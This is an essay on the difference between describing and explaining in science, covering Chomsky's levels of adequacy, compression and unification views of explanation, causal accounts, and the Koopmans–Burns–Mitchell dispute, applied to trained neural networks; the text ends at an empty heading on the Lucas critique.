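# Description versus explanation in science, and what interpretability can explain about neural networks

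## Chomsky's distinction between describing and explaining

A scientific description of a system states what the system does, while an explanation states why it does that and not something else. People can have an excellent description for a long time without an explanation, as they did with the planets. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Astronomers could use these rules to predict where Mars would be next spring, but the rules didn't explain why orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton explained this in 1687 by proposing that every body attracts every other with a force that weakens as the square of the distance. Kepler's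 rules follow from that law and Newton's laws of motion, apart from small deviations because the planets also pull on one another. The essay *Harvard and MIT Study* adds that an explanation need not be final, since Newton's framework holds only at low speeds but still explains in a way that Kepler's does not.

Machine learning has made description without explanation much more common. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training fits to data. Networks now forecast the weather and predict the shapes of proteins, often very well, but the people who train them frequently have no equivalent of Newton's law and only partly understand how the networks work. Linguists faced a version of this problem in the 1960s, when Noam Chomsky asked what a grammar has to achieve beyond fitting the sentences that people utter.

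### Three levels of adequacy

*Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965) treats a grammar as a theory of a language. Chomsky defines a generative grammar as an explicit system of rules that assigns a structure to each sentence without relying on the reader's good sense. Such a theory can succeed at different levels.

The lowest level is observational adequacy. A grammar reaches it by correctly sorting the observed strings of words into those that belong to the language and those that do not. A list of recorded sentences would be observationally adequate for that record but useless for judging new sentences. Chomsky named this level a year before *Aspects*, and the chapter in *Aspects* names only the two levels above it. Outside linguistics, a model is observationally adequate if it agrees with the observed data, whatever its internal form.

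Descriptive adequacy is a stricter standard. A grammar meets it, in Chomsky's words, to the extent that it "correctly describes the intrinsic competence of the idealized native speaker". Competence is what a speaker knows of the language. Chomsky distinguishes it from performance, the actual use of language, which includes false starts, memory lapses and changes of plan. Competence is mostly tacit. Speakers apply rules they cannot state, and their opinions about those rules may be wrong. Linguists therefore check a grammar against speakers' judgements of clear cases, including what a sentence can and cannot mean. For other systems, a descriptively adequate account is one that correctly describes the system's inner organisation.

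Explanatory adequacy is a property of a general theory of language, of which particular grammars are instances. A child hears a limited sample of speech, which Chomsky calls the primary linguistic data, and ends up with a grammar. A linguistic theory has explanatory adequacy to the extent that it selects the descriptively adequate grammar on the basis of that sample, and so explains why the speaker has this grammar rather than another that fits the same sample. In the wider sense, an account has explanatory adequacy if it explains why a system has one organisation and not another that fits the same data.

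### "Persuade" and "expect"

Chomsky shows how far fitting the sentences falls short of capturing what a speaker knows with a pair that looks harmless:

- I persuaded John to leave.
- I expected John to leave.

Apart from the verb the two match word for word, and most people's first impression is that they have the same structure. Chomsky's test is to put in a longer clause and then recast that clause in the passive:

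- I persuaded a specialist to examine John. / I persuaded John to be examined by a specialist.
- I expected a specialist to examine John. / I expected John to be examined by a specialist.

The two sentences with "expected" are true in exactly the same circumstances. But either sentence with "persuaded" could be true without the other, because in one I persuaded a specialist and in the other I persuaded John.

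Chomsky accounts for this by giving the verbs different underlying structures. "Persuade" takes an object and a whole sentence: I – persuaded – a specialist – *a specialist will examine John*. "Expect" takes only the sentence: I – expected – *a specialist will examine John*. Making the inner sentence passive doesn't change its content, so the expectation stays the same. But "persuade" also has an object outside the inner sentence, and replacing the specialist with John there changes who was persuaded. Chomsky calls the underlying arrangement the deep structure and the visible one the surface structure. He also remarks that no English grammar he could find, including his own earlier sketches, had noted the difference, although every speaker of English respected it.

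In *Vocabulary Matters*, a commentary on this part of *Aspects*, Pietroski gives further tests. "I persuaded John that he should leave" is good English, but "I persuaded that John would leave" is not. The pattern reverses with "expect", where "I expected that John would leave" is fine but "I expected John that he should leave" is not.

He also shows how demanding descriptive adequacy is. If speakers can understand a string of words in exactly *n* ways, the grammar must assign it exactly the right *n* structures. "Mary saw the boy walking towards the railway station" has three readings: Mary was walking, she saw a boy who was walking, or she watched him walk. Yet "What did Mary see the boy walking towards?" has only the last of these. We could invent a language with the same strings as English in which the question had all three readings. A grammar of that language would sort English strings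 correctly but still be wrong about English, so sorting strings correctly is not enough to determine what speakers know.

### Why Chomsky wanted a third level

Although a descriptively adequate grammar of English would be a large achievement, Chomsky thought it was too little to aim for, because conflicting theories can often cover the same large mass of data. Coverage alone therefore does little to show which theory is right. He argued that more useful evidence comes from facts that one theory can accommodate only by ad hoc additions but its rival can derive from a general assumption about the form of human language.

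The child faces the linguist's problem in another form. Many grammars are compatible with what any child hears, and children in the same community nevertheless arrive at much the same one. Chomsky infers that they start with something that narrows the choice, and he lists what a theory of that starting point must contain:

1. the class of possible sentences;
2. the class of possible structures for them;
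3. the class of possible grammars, *G₁*, *G₂* and so on;
4. a function that gives the structure which each grammar assigns to each sentence;
5. an evaluation measure *m*, which ranks the grammars.

Given a sample of speech *D*, the procedure discards every grammar that conflicts with *D* and picks the remaining one that the evaluation measure *m* ranks highest. Chomsky calls a theory with only the first four parts descriptive, and adding the evaluation measure makes it explanatory. He insists that the choice of measure is a factual hypothesis rather than a mere preference for simplicity. Two grammars that agree on *D* can disagree about a sentence outside *D*, so different measures make different predictions about adult speakers. He compares choosing a measure to finding the value of a physical constant.

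Chomsky also warns that attaching a measure to a descriptive theory will usually fail, because the class of possible grammars is too wide for any formal property to pick out the right ones. Most of the work is in narrowing the class, but a narrow class may exclude languages that people speak. He wanted a hypothesis about the child's starting point that was rich enough to account for learning and still consistent with the known diversity of languages, and he wrote that nobody could yet formulate one. According to *Levels of adequacy*, a scholarly summary of the scheme, the tension between the descriptive and explanatory goals led to important developments in his linguistics over the next half century.

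Such a hypothesis can be refuted. Children are not born to learn a particular language, so a proposal modelled on English fails if it cannot produce an adequate grammar of Japanese from what a child in Osaka hears. Chomsky conceded that large-scale explanatory adequacy was "Utopian" in the linguistics of 1965, but he thought small-scale attempts at it had produced most of the evidence that seriously bore on linguistic structure.

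This is a special sense of "explain", because a theory that met the standard would show which grammar the data and the child's starting point jointly determine, without following the learning process through time. Pietroski stresses that Chomsky calls the construction of an acquisition model an "abstract problem", and compares the actual course of acquisition to the motion of many bodies under gravity and to many weather patterns, where so many factors interact that a theory of each episode may not be possible. Chomsky's own answer also relies on innate knowledge of grammar, against the empiricist view that general learning procedures suffice, a dispute he treated as factual. Others can ask questions of the same form without taking his side in that dispute.

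### From grammar to weather, proteins and prices

Bill Benzon, a writer on literature and cognition, extends the distinction to other sciences in *On Method*, a working paper from April 2026. The paper considers trained models of the weather, protein folding, chess, language, asset prices, cinema ticket sales and the nineteenth-century novel. It is largely the transcript of a three-day dialogue between Benzon and Claude, Anthropic's language model, and Claude wrote much of the analysis in reply to his questions. The paper is more useful for comparing the cases than as evidence about any one of them.

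Benzon began with a puzzle from economics, a model of asset prices with 360,000 parameters that defied intuitive understanding, and then looked for similar cases. He argues that all the systems he discusses are computationally irreducible, which for Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, means that finding out exactly what they will do takes a certain unavoidable amount of computation. They are still compressible, meaning that they have enough regularity for a training procedure to produce a useful model much smaller than the system. In *A Quick Ramble* (2026), written two days after he posted the paper, Benzon takes compressibility as a sign of order, since a wholly random process would have no regularities for a model to use. He concludes that the models are descriptive and that each discipline has to find its own explanations. He thinks science already has explanatory theories for the weather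 and protein folding, grounded in a fundamental understanding of the system, but has none for chess, asset pricing or cultural evolution. He does not place language, which the paper also discusses, in either group.

Benzon uses "descriptive" in a weaker sense than Chomsky does. A network that correctly forecasts tomorrow's temperature has observational adequacy. Its forecasts don't show whether its internal steps correspond to anything in the atmosphere, just as perfectly sorting English strings into grammatical and ungrammatical doesn't show what a speaker knows. Most of what Benzon calls description therefore reaches only the lowest of Chomsky's three levels, unless someone shows that a model's internal structure matches that of its subject.

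His two lists also conflate having a fundamental theory of a system with having an account of why the system is organised as it is. A fundamental theory consists of known laws or rules for the system's parts, from which its behaviour follows in principle. Chess has such a theory by this definition. Benzon himself, in *Computation, Chess, and Language in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls the game finite and rule-governed, and its rules fit on a page and determine every legal continuation. That makes its fundamental theory more complete than that of meteorology. Yet players lack a general account of why some moves are better than others, and the rules do not provide one.

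Protein folding is another example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the physics of its atoms governs the folding. In an interview quoted in Benzon's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun on Computational Compressibility* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimates that an average protein has roughly 10^300 possible shapes, far too many to search one by one. DeepMind's AlphaFold network learned patterns from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over three or four decades, and it can propose a plausible shape for a new chain within seconds. A biochemist may have both the physical laws and an accurate prediction, and still be unable to say why a chain takes one shape when a slightly different chain does not.

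Yann LeCun, another computer scientist in the same set of interviews, gives an example from materials. Two sheets of carbon, each one atom thick, become a superconductor when an experimenter stacks them and rotates one by about 1.1 degrees. The equations of quantum mechanics apply to every electron in the sheets, but LeCun says the collective effect is extremely difficult to explain. He thinks nobody can usefully reduce such properties to a few equations from which the behaviour follows. A better theory might one day do so, but the example shows that scientists can know the laws governing the parts without being able to explain how the parts behave together.

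A science can also explain why a system has the organisation it has without knowing the rules for its parts. In a note to *Aspects*, Chomsky says that linguists need not assume anything about the physiological basis of linguistic knowledge. If his programme had succeeded, it would have explained why English speakers have the grammar they have without any laws about neurons. Benzon's sorting mostly depends on whether people know the rules for a system's parts, while explanatory adequacy depends on what singles out the actual organisation from its rivals.

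### A network as a model and as a thing to explain

Scientists can use a neural network as a model of something else or study the network itself. DeepMind's GraphCast models the weather, so a meteorologist compares its forecasts with the atmosphere and may hope to learn about storms from it. GraphCast is also a system with some 37 million weights, set by training on four decades of weather records. A researcher may ask which internal quantities it computes on the way to a forecast, and that question is about the network even if the answer involves storms. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the internal computations by which a trained network produces its outputs, studies networks in this second way.

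A neural network can serve as a model of something else or be the object to be explained, and evidence about it in one role does not necessarily apply to the other. GraphCast's accurate forecasts do not show how it produces them. A correct account of its internal steps might teach a meteorologist nothing about the atmosphere, if those steps exploit regularities in the records that have no counterpart in the physics. The two roles are especially easy to confuse with language models, because a language model is both a candidate model of human language and a puzzling object itself. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) is the latest contribution to an ongoing dispute over whether language models can inform the study of language at all.

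Chomsky's levels apply surprisingly well to a network in its second role. A summary that predicts the network's outputs is observationally adequate, and a correct account of its internal computations is descriptively adequate. The third level fits a network better than it fits the weather, because a network, unlike the atmosphere, acquired its organisation from a sample of data. The training set corresponds to the child's primary linguistic data, and many different settings of the weights would fit it about equally well. An explanation in Chomsky's sense would have to show why training arrived at these particular weights.

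The fundamental theory of a neural network is complete from the start. The network's engineers have every weight, know every arithmetical operation, and can reproduce any output exactly given enough computing time. Scientists know the parts of hardly any natural system so fully. Yet the engineers may be unable to explain how the network does what it does, or why training led it to work that way.

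## The view that a good compact description is an explanation

Some physicists have thought that science needs nothing beyond a good description. Gustav Kirchhoff began his lectures on mechanics, published in 1876, by saying that the task of mechanics is to describe the motions that occur in nature completely and in the simplest way. He deliberately left out the causes of motion because he found talk of forces as causes obscure. If he was right, Newton did the same kind of work as Kepler but described more motions with fewer principles.

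Ernst Mach, an Austrian physicist and philosopher, argued that the purpose of a compact description is to save mental effort. When light passes from air into water, the sine of the ray's angle from the perpendicular in air, divided by the sine of its angle in water, is always the same number. Someone who remembers this rule and the number can work out every case, though nobody could memorise them all individually. Mach held that the law contains nothing beyond the cases and is only easier to remember.

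The French physicist Pierre Duhem reached a similar position in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He defined a physical theory as a system of mathematical propositions, derived from a few principles, that represents a set of experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible. He denied that such a theory explains anything, because he thought explaining meant uncovering the reality behind appearances, which was a job for metaphysics. But he believed that as theories improve, the order they give to the laws comes closer to a real order in nature.

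Kirchhoff, Mach and Duhem offered compact description in place of explanation. In the 1970s some philosophers began to argue that the right kind of compact description is an explanation.

### Deriving many facts from few patterns

These philosophers wanted to replace an account that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948. Hempel held that an explanation is an argument whose premises include at least one law of nature and whose conclusion describes the event being explained. He thought such an argument gives understanding by showing that the event was to be expected. Michael Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, objected that expecting something is different from understanding it. A falling barometer gives us good reason to expect a storm but doesn't tell us why the storm is coming. Friedman also rejected the theory that explanations make strange things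 familiar. Physicists explain the familiar behaviour of light by electromagnetic waves, which are much stranger, and most people are familiar with refrigerators without understanding them.

Friedman asks early on why the planets obey Kepler's laws. His general answer is that science gives us understanding by reducing the number of independent brute facts, which we have to accept without explanation. Before Newton, astronomers had to accept Kepler's three laws and Galileo's law of falling bodies as separate brute facts. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation yield all four, at least approximately. Gravitation may itself remain a brute fact, but Friedman points out that a fact can explain others even if nobody understands why it holds.

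Counting the facts is difficult because anyone can join Kepler's laws and a law about gases with "and", call the result one law, and derive each part from it. Doing so explains neither part. Friedman tried to prevent this by counting only laws that scientists could accept independently of one another. His definition had technical faults, and *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, a later paper, judges that his account did not succeed.

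In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), Philip Kitcher kept the idea that explaining is unifying, and he gave a fuller version in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989). In the later paper he counts patterns of argument instead of facts. A pattern consists of an argument with blanks in it, instructions for filling them, and a record of which lines are premises and which follow from them. A Newtonian pattern might be to list the forces on a body, set their total equal to its mass times its acceleration, and solve for its path. Filling in the blanks for Mars, a comet or a cannonball gives a different derivation from the same pattern.

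Kitcher calls the set of derivations that best unifies a community's beliefs its explanatory store, and a derivation explains only if it belongs to that set. A set unifies better if it yields more conclusions, uses fewer argument patterns, or uses more stringent patterns, meaning ones that few arguments fit. Without the stringency requirement, an empty pattern that any argument fits would unify best. Kitcher also forbids selective use, so someone who accepts a pattern as explaining the path of Mars must accept it for Venus too. He gives no formula for weighing these factors against one another, and he allows that in some possible cases no set would be clearly the best.

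### Compression and Kepler's third law

Daniel Wilkenfeld applies a related idea to people in *Understanding as Compression* (2019). He argues that one person understands a subject better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. He describes a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam. The student would have been lost if he had forgotten one line, but an experienced logician remembers the strategy and the rules and can rebuild the rest. *Compressing Graphs*, a later paper, builds on this link between understanding and compression and proposes that what a person understands has the form of a compressible graph.

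Wilkenfeld measures compactness by minimum description length. The rule is to choose the hypothesis *H* that minimises

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*),

where *L*(*H*) is the length of the hypothesis and *L*(*D*|*H*) is the length of the data *D* for someone who already has the hypothesis. A vague hypothesis is short but leaves most of the data to write out. An elaborate one may leave nothing to write out but be as long as the data.

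The figures Kepler used in 1618 are a small example. Suppose someone knows each planet's distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance, and wants to record the planets' orbital periods to the nearest day. By Kepler's third law, each period is 365 days times the distance to the power 3/2.

| Planet | Distance | Period (days) | Kepler's rule | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.389 | 88 | 89 | −1 |
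| Venus | 0.724 | 225 | 225 | 0 |
| Earth | 1 | 365 | 365 | 0 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 687 | 687 | 0 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 4,333 | 4,328 | +5 |
| Saturn | 9.510 | 10,759 | 10,704 | +55 |

A bit is one yes-or-no choice, and 14 bits can represent any whole number up to 16,383, which is enough for Saturn's period. A plain list of six periods takes 6 × 14 = 84 bits. If the reader already knows that Kepler's rule is a constant times a power of the distance, the rule takes 14 bits for the constant 365 and 4 bits each for the 3 and the 2 in the exponent, or 22 bits in all. The six corrections all lie between −64 and +63, so they take 7 bits each, or 42 bits, which brings the total for the rule and corrections to 64 bits.

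| Hypothesis | *L*(*H*) | *L*(*D*\|*H*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, only a list | 0 | 84 | 84 |
| Period = 365 × distance | 22 | 84 | 106 |
| Period = 365 × distance^(3/2) | 22 | 42 | 64 |
| A curve with six free coefficients | at least 84 | 0 | at least 84 |

The simple proportion takes more space than the list, because its corrections run to thousands of days and are as long to write out as the periods themselves. The curve with six coefficients passes through every point, but stating its coefficients takes at least as much space as the list, because a curve that can fit any six periods needs a different setting for each possible list. Better constants would reduce Kepler's rule to 58 bits and the simple proportion to 88, but the ranking would stay the same.

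With six planets, the margin in favour of Kepler's rule is small and depends partly on the code. Wilkenfeld notes that the choice of language matters little once the data are rich enough, and here each new planet would favour the rule further. Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, follows the rule to within 0.1 per cent, but a list of the six older periods gives no way to predict its period.

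Wilkenfeld sees this as the main value of compression, since a person who remembers every quirk of the data will carry its noise into new cases. But if 22 points scatter around a simple curve, recording them with a complicated curve may take less space than using the simple curve and a list of its errors. Wilkenfeld concedes that the complicated curve then gives more understanding of those 22 points, but says the simple one gives more understanding of their place in the wider world. How much a description explains therefore depends on which data it has to cover.

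### The flagpole and its shadow

Favoring compact descriptions helps exclude irrelevant information from explanations. In an example Kitcher discusses, a magician casts a spell on some table salt and drops it in water. All salt under this spell dissolves, so Hempel's rules permit an explanation that mentions the spell. But chemists already have a pattern for deriving that any such salt dissolves from facts about its molecules, and mentioning the spell makes the description longer without adding a conclusion.

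The direction of explanation is a harder problem for this view. A flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres when the Sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Anyone who knows the Sun's elevation and that light travels in straight lines can calculate the shadow from the pole or the pole from the shadow. But the pole's height explains the shadow's length, and not the other way round.

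Minimum description length alone doesn't account for why a pole's height explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse. The height and the formula take about as much space to record as the shadow's length and the formula. More measurements don't help. If someone records the shadow's length and the Sun's elevation every hour, we can recover every length from the elevations and either the pole's height or the first shadow's length.

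Kitcher replies that scientists explain the sizes of things in general, including windows, mountains, stars and living things, by how each thing formed and what has happened to it since. The pole is 10 metres tall because somebody planned that height and nothing has shortened it. Adding derivations from shadows would give scientists one more pattern of derivation but no new conclusions, and if they used only derivations from shadows, they could not explain the size of anything in the dark.

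An opponent may answer that an object in the dark still has a disposition to cast a shadow of a definite length if someone lights it. Kitcher extends this suggestion to a sheet of clear glass, which would cast a shadow if someone coated it, and to an embryo's gut, which would cast one if someone unrolled it first. He objects that these dispositions are many unrelated properties under one name, and he bans patterns that use such artificial groupings. The ban seems reasonable, but it does not follow from counting patterns. Kitcher takes the standard of artificiality from the language that scientists share, so his reply needs a prior judgement about which groupings are natural.

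Kitcher also reverses the usual relation between causes and explanations. Most people would say that a shadow's length doesn't explain the pole's height because it doesn't cause that height. According to Kitcher, people come to regard shadows as depending on poles because the most unified set of derivations derives the lengths of shadows from the heights of poles.

Planetary motion makes this difficult to maintain. Newton's equations work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so an astronomer can calculate next year's position of Mars from today's motion, or today's position from next year's motion. Both calculations fit the same pattern and apply to the same range of cases, yet only the earlier state seems to explain the later one. A unificationist could consistently reply that mechanics gives no basis for this preference, but would then give up the kind of intuition that Kitcher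 tried to respect in the flagpole case.

### Why Kepler's law holds

Newton's account of Kepler's third law also looks like a counterexample at first. For a circular orbit the derivation is short. Gravity supplies the force that keeps a planet of mass *m* on a circle of radius *r* around a Sun of mass *M*:

*GMm*/*r*² = 4π²*mr*/*T*²,

and therefore

*T*² = (4π²/*GM*) *r*³,

where *T* is the period and *G* is the constant of gravitation. The planet's mass cancels, which is why one rule serves for both Mercury and Jupiter, and the constant in the rule depends on the mass of the Sun. But as a way of recording six periods, Newton's laws are worse than Kepler's rule. They take longer to state and hardly reduce the corrections. If compression of those periods were all that mattered, Kepler would have the better explanation.

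Unificationists answer by including more data. Jupiter's moons obey a rule of the same form as Kepler's, but with a different constant that has to be recorded separately. In Newton's theory that constant depends on Jupiter's mass, which also determines how strongly Jupiter pulls on Saturn and the Sun. Because the Sun moves in response, Jupiter's period is about two days shorter than that of a very light planet at the same distance. Newton's laws therefore account for some of the corrections that have to be added to Kepler's rule. When the data also include comets, tides and falling stones, Newton's description is far shorter than a separate rule for each.

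This is strong evidence for the view, because the theory that scientists regard as the explanation is also the one that compresses best over a wide enough range. But Newton's formula has the further advantage of including the Sun's mass, so it gives the period the Earth would have if that mass were different. With twice the Sun's mass and the same orbit, a year would last about 258 days. Kepler's rule has no term for the Sun's mass, so it can't be used to work this out. On causal accounts of explanation, Newton's theory is explanatory because it can answer such questions, whereas unificationists treat this ability as a result of finding the right patterns.

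### Theories with billions of parameters

In the essay *Billion-Parameter Theories* (2026), Sean Linehan argues that scientists were wrong to assume that theories short enough to fit on a page, like Newton's laws, would work for everything. For complex systems they found mainly general descriptions. If they know that a system follows a power law, for instance, they can predict the overall shape of what will happen but not the details, so they can't intervene precisely. Linehan thinks a large language model does better. It is vastly smaller than the whole of human language use, and it lets people make predictions and ask what would happen in other circumstances. He concludes that the model is a theory of human language use "in every sense that matters".

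Minimum description length is compatible with this claim, because a hypothesis with billions of parameters can beat a short one if it shortens the description of an enormous body of data enough to make up for its own length. Wilkenfeld's account is harder to reconcile with the claim, because he ties understanding to what people can do with the information in their own heads. On his account, a scientist may use a computer and still understand her subject if she knows what kind of result to expect or remembers past results. But someone who only knows how to start a program that makes predictions understands very little.

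The physicist David Deutsch proposes another test in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which is that a good explanation must be hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to account for. The Greek myth that winter comes from Demeter's grief for her daughter fails, since another god with another sorrow would explain winter equally well. The explanation that seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis passes, because it also implies that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons, and changing any part of it would spoil it. Deutsch also values reach, an explanation's ability to solve problems beyond the one that prompted it. The weights of a large network seem easy to vary, since many different settings would fit the same training data about equally well.

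Linehan answers by separating two layers of theory. The trained weights are large and specific to one subject, and he expects a theory of a particular economy or climate will always be vast. The architecture, the general design that can learn many subjects, may be compact and universal. He suggests it could be the kind of explanation Deutsch wants.

If the reach lies in the architecture, however, it doesn't help much with any particular system. A design that can learn English, the weather or share prices equally well can't explain why English has the structure it has. Chomsky's evaluation measure faced the same difficulty when the class of possible grammars was too wide. "Train a network on records of this system and read off its prediction" is a single pattern with a huge number of conclusions, but it isn't stringent, as Kitcher's test requires, because almost any system fits it. A good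 theory of the architecture might explain why one way of learning works on so many subjects, but it would be a theory of learning rather than of the economy or the climate.

### When parsimony helps

Linehan's argument also casts doubt on the old preference for simple theories. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues argue that this preference helps in some circumstances and harms in others. They point out that people call a model "parsimonious" either because it has few meaningful parts or because it could fit only a narrow range of data. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, has many theoretical parts but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is parsimonious only in the sense of being inflexible. Dubova and colleagues group description length with flexibility, so a short description need not have few parts.

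A restrictive assumption improves predictions if it is correct. If most untested drugs do nothing, a model that starts by assuming a drug has no effect will usually predict well, especially with noisy data. A model that assumes aspirin has no side effects will predict badly, because aspirin has proven effects on the body.

Dubova and colleagues show that extra parameters can sometimes reduce overfitting, the usual objection to large models. In their illustration, the data come from a cubic curve. A straight line predicts poorly, a cubic predicts well, a polynomial of degree 20 predicts poorly, and one of degree 1,000 predicts well again. Statisticians call this double descent, because the error falls, rises and falls a second time as the number of parameters grows. Of the many curves that would fit the data, the fitting procedure tends to find smooth ones, which restricts the model even without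 an explicit constraint. A count of parameters can therefore make a trained network look less compact than it is, which supports part of Linehan's case. Dubova and colleagues leave open how well such models work in entirely new settings.

They also warn that a small model can give a false picture of the world. In one study, the relation between the price of a LEGO set and the minimum age on its box came out positive, negative or absent, depending on which other factors the model included, such as the number and weight of the pieces. A model with only age and price may summarise a shop's catalogue well, but it would poorly predict what would happen if the shop printed a different age on a box. A small model can also be hard to understand. A nonlinear model with a single parameter can produce anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant.

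Dubova and colleagues suggest that scientists sometimes start with a complex model and then simplify it. A simple model distilled from a complex one can capture more of the structure than a simple model fitted directly to the data. For example, psychologists trained a complex model on about 40 million moral decisions from the Moral Machine experiment, then used it to refine simpler models based on theories of moral judgement. The refined models clarified which psychological factors contribute to people's decisions. The complex model helped the psychologists develop a theory they could state, which is a more modest role than the one Linehan proposes.

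## The view that an explanation must identify causes

Philosophers who think an explanation must identify causes have a direct answer to the flagpole problem. The pole produces the shadow by blocking sunlight, but the shadow does not make the pole 10 metres tall. Unlike Kitcher, who started from derivations, these causal theorists start from causes, but they disagree about what a cause is.

### Processes, interventions and mechanisms

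The American philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984) that explaining an event means showing which causal processes and interactions led to it. His test for a causal process is whether it can carry a mark, which is a change made at one point that persists further along. For example, a rotating lamp in the middle of a round building throws a spot of light that moves around the wall. If someone holds red glass in the beam near the lamp, the light stays red all the way to the wall. If she holds the glass against the wall, the spot turns red there but is white again further on. The beam is therefore a causal process and the moving spot is not. We could predict the spot's path perfectly, but its position at one moment does not produce its position at the next.

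Salmon's test is too permissive, because a billiard ball can carry a smudge of chalk across the table as well as its momentum, but only the momentum explains where the ball goes. Newton's theory of gravity is also a problem for Salmon, since in it the Sun pulls on Mars across empty space with no process connecting them.

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward bases causation on interventions rather than processes. He holds that one quantity *X* causes another, *Y*, if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*. An intervention changes one part of a system from outside. It must set *X* regardless of *X*'s usual causes, affect *Y* only through *X*, and be independent of anything else that affects *Y*. Moving a barometer's needle by hand meets these conditions and brings no storm, so the needle's position does not cause storms. Nobody has to be able to carry out the intervention, so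 it makes sense to ask how long a year would be if the Sun had twice its mass. For Woodward, an explanation is information about what would have happened if things had been different.

This also supports the common belief that Mars's earlier position explains its later one, although Newton's equations can be used to calculate either position from the other. A push today would change where Mars is next year but not where it was last year. Woodward admits that his definition of an intervention already uses the idea of a cause, so it can't reduce causes to something simpler, but it can still help people test one causal claim by relying on others. He also doesn't require an explanation to include a universal law. For example, the rule that a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it explains the stretching under lighter weights, even though the rule fails once the weight is large enough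 to deform the spring.

Biologists often explain things without citing laws. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver say that biologists describe mechanisms, which are parts and activities organised so that they regularly bring about some result. When one nerve cell signals to another, an electrical pulse reaches the end of the first cell and opens channels in its membrane. Calcium flows in and makes small sacs merge with the membrane and release a chemical into the gap between the cells. The chemical binds to receptors on the second cell. A biologist who doesn't know one of these steps has only a sketch of the mechanism.

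David Kaplan and Craver apply this view to models in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They argue that a model is explanatory only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations in the mechanism. The model may still simplify and leave things out. Their requirement is close to descriptive adequacy.

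One model they reject is about fingers. Someone who wags both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and keeps speeding up will suddenly find them moving in mirror image. The model describes this with

d*φ*/d*t* = −*a* sin *φ* − 2*b* sin 2*φ*,

where *φ* is 0° when the fingers mirror each other and 180° when they move in parallel. Near 180°, a small deviation grows at the rate *a* − 4*b*. Parallel motion therefore becomes unstable once *b*/*a* falls below 1/4, and the modellers assume that this ratio falls as the fingers speed up. Kaplan and Craver object that *a* and *b* don't stand for anything in the nerves or muscles. Defenders reply that the model correctly predicts what happens at other speeds and after a disturbance. By Woodward's standard it may then explain why speeding up causes the switch, even though it fails Kaplan and Craver's requirement.

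### Koopmans against Burns and Mitchell

Economists had a similar dispute in the 1940s over booms and recessions. Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, published *Measuring Business Cycles* in 1946. They marked the peaks and troughs in long records such as those of pig iron production, orders for railway freight cars and the number of shares traded. They then divided every cycle into nine stages and averaged each stage over many cycles. They planned to observe business cycles as systematically as they could before trying to explain them.

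Koopmans (1947), in *Measurement Without Theory*, placed Burns and Mitchell's book in the "Kepler stage" of economics. He agreed that Kepler's regularities had prepared the way for Newton, but pointed out that Newton also had Galileo's experiments. Economists can't vary one cause at a time in a whole economy, but they do know something about the motives of consumers and firms. Koopmans thought Burns and Mitchell were wrong to leave that knowledge out.

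Koopmans argued that even measurement needs theory. Burns and Mitchell's average cycles had sharp corners at the peaks and troughs, which suggests an economy that moves in one direction until it meets a limit such as full capacity. A rounded curve would suggest one that swings around an equilibrium. But Burns and Mitchell had placed each trough at a low point in its record, so chance dips made the average trough look deeper and sharper than it was. Koopmans accepted that other evidence showed sharp corners in many cycles, but he objected that these averages could not settle the question.

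Another difficulty is that several relations hold in an economy at once. The price and quantity of wheat, for example, depend on how both buyers and farmers respond to prices. A record of prices and quantities reflects both responses, and many different pairs of responses can fit it. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the evidence is enough to determine one account. Koopmans thought that without experiments economists could solve it only by specifying the form of each relation, especially which variables enter it. In 1941 Koopmans had also warned that economic records are so closely related that a "good fit" is easy to get by choosing a few of them.

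His main concern was policy. He called a regularity that nobody has traced to people's behaviour, institutional rules and the technology of production "an instrument of unknown reliability". The regularity will last as long as everything that produces it stays the same, but a new policy may change one of those things. Economists who know only the regularity can't tell whether it will survive the change.

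Rutledge Vining, a junior member of the Bureau's staff, replied in 1949. Fucidji and Neris give a sympathetic account of his reply in *Another look at Wesley C. Mitchell's Economic Methodology*. Vining said that Burns and Mitchell were looking for hypotheses, whereas Koopmans's statistical methods were for testing hypotheses that economists already had. He also doubted that economists could deduce the behaviour of a whole economy from the motives of individuals. He argued that an economy might have "behavior characteristics of its own", and that nobody had shown that Koopmans's kind of theory could adequately account for them.

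The dispute was also between rival schools. Dimand and Rivot (2020), in *The Cowles Commission and the Emerging Chicago School*, report that the economist Milton Friedman, a former student of Burns and Mitchell, argued in 1950 that Mitchell's work was theory of a kind unfashionable at Cowles. Fucidji and Neris add that Burns and Mitchell had chosen what to measure after studying nine theories of the business cycle. But they think Vining missed the point about policy, and they seem right. Kepler's example supports Vining's case for looking for regularities first, but it doesn't help a government predict what will happen if it changes the conditions under which the regularities arose.

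### The Lucas critique

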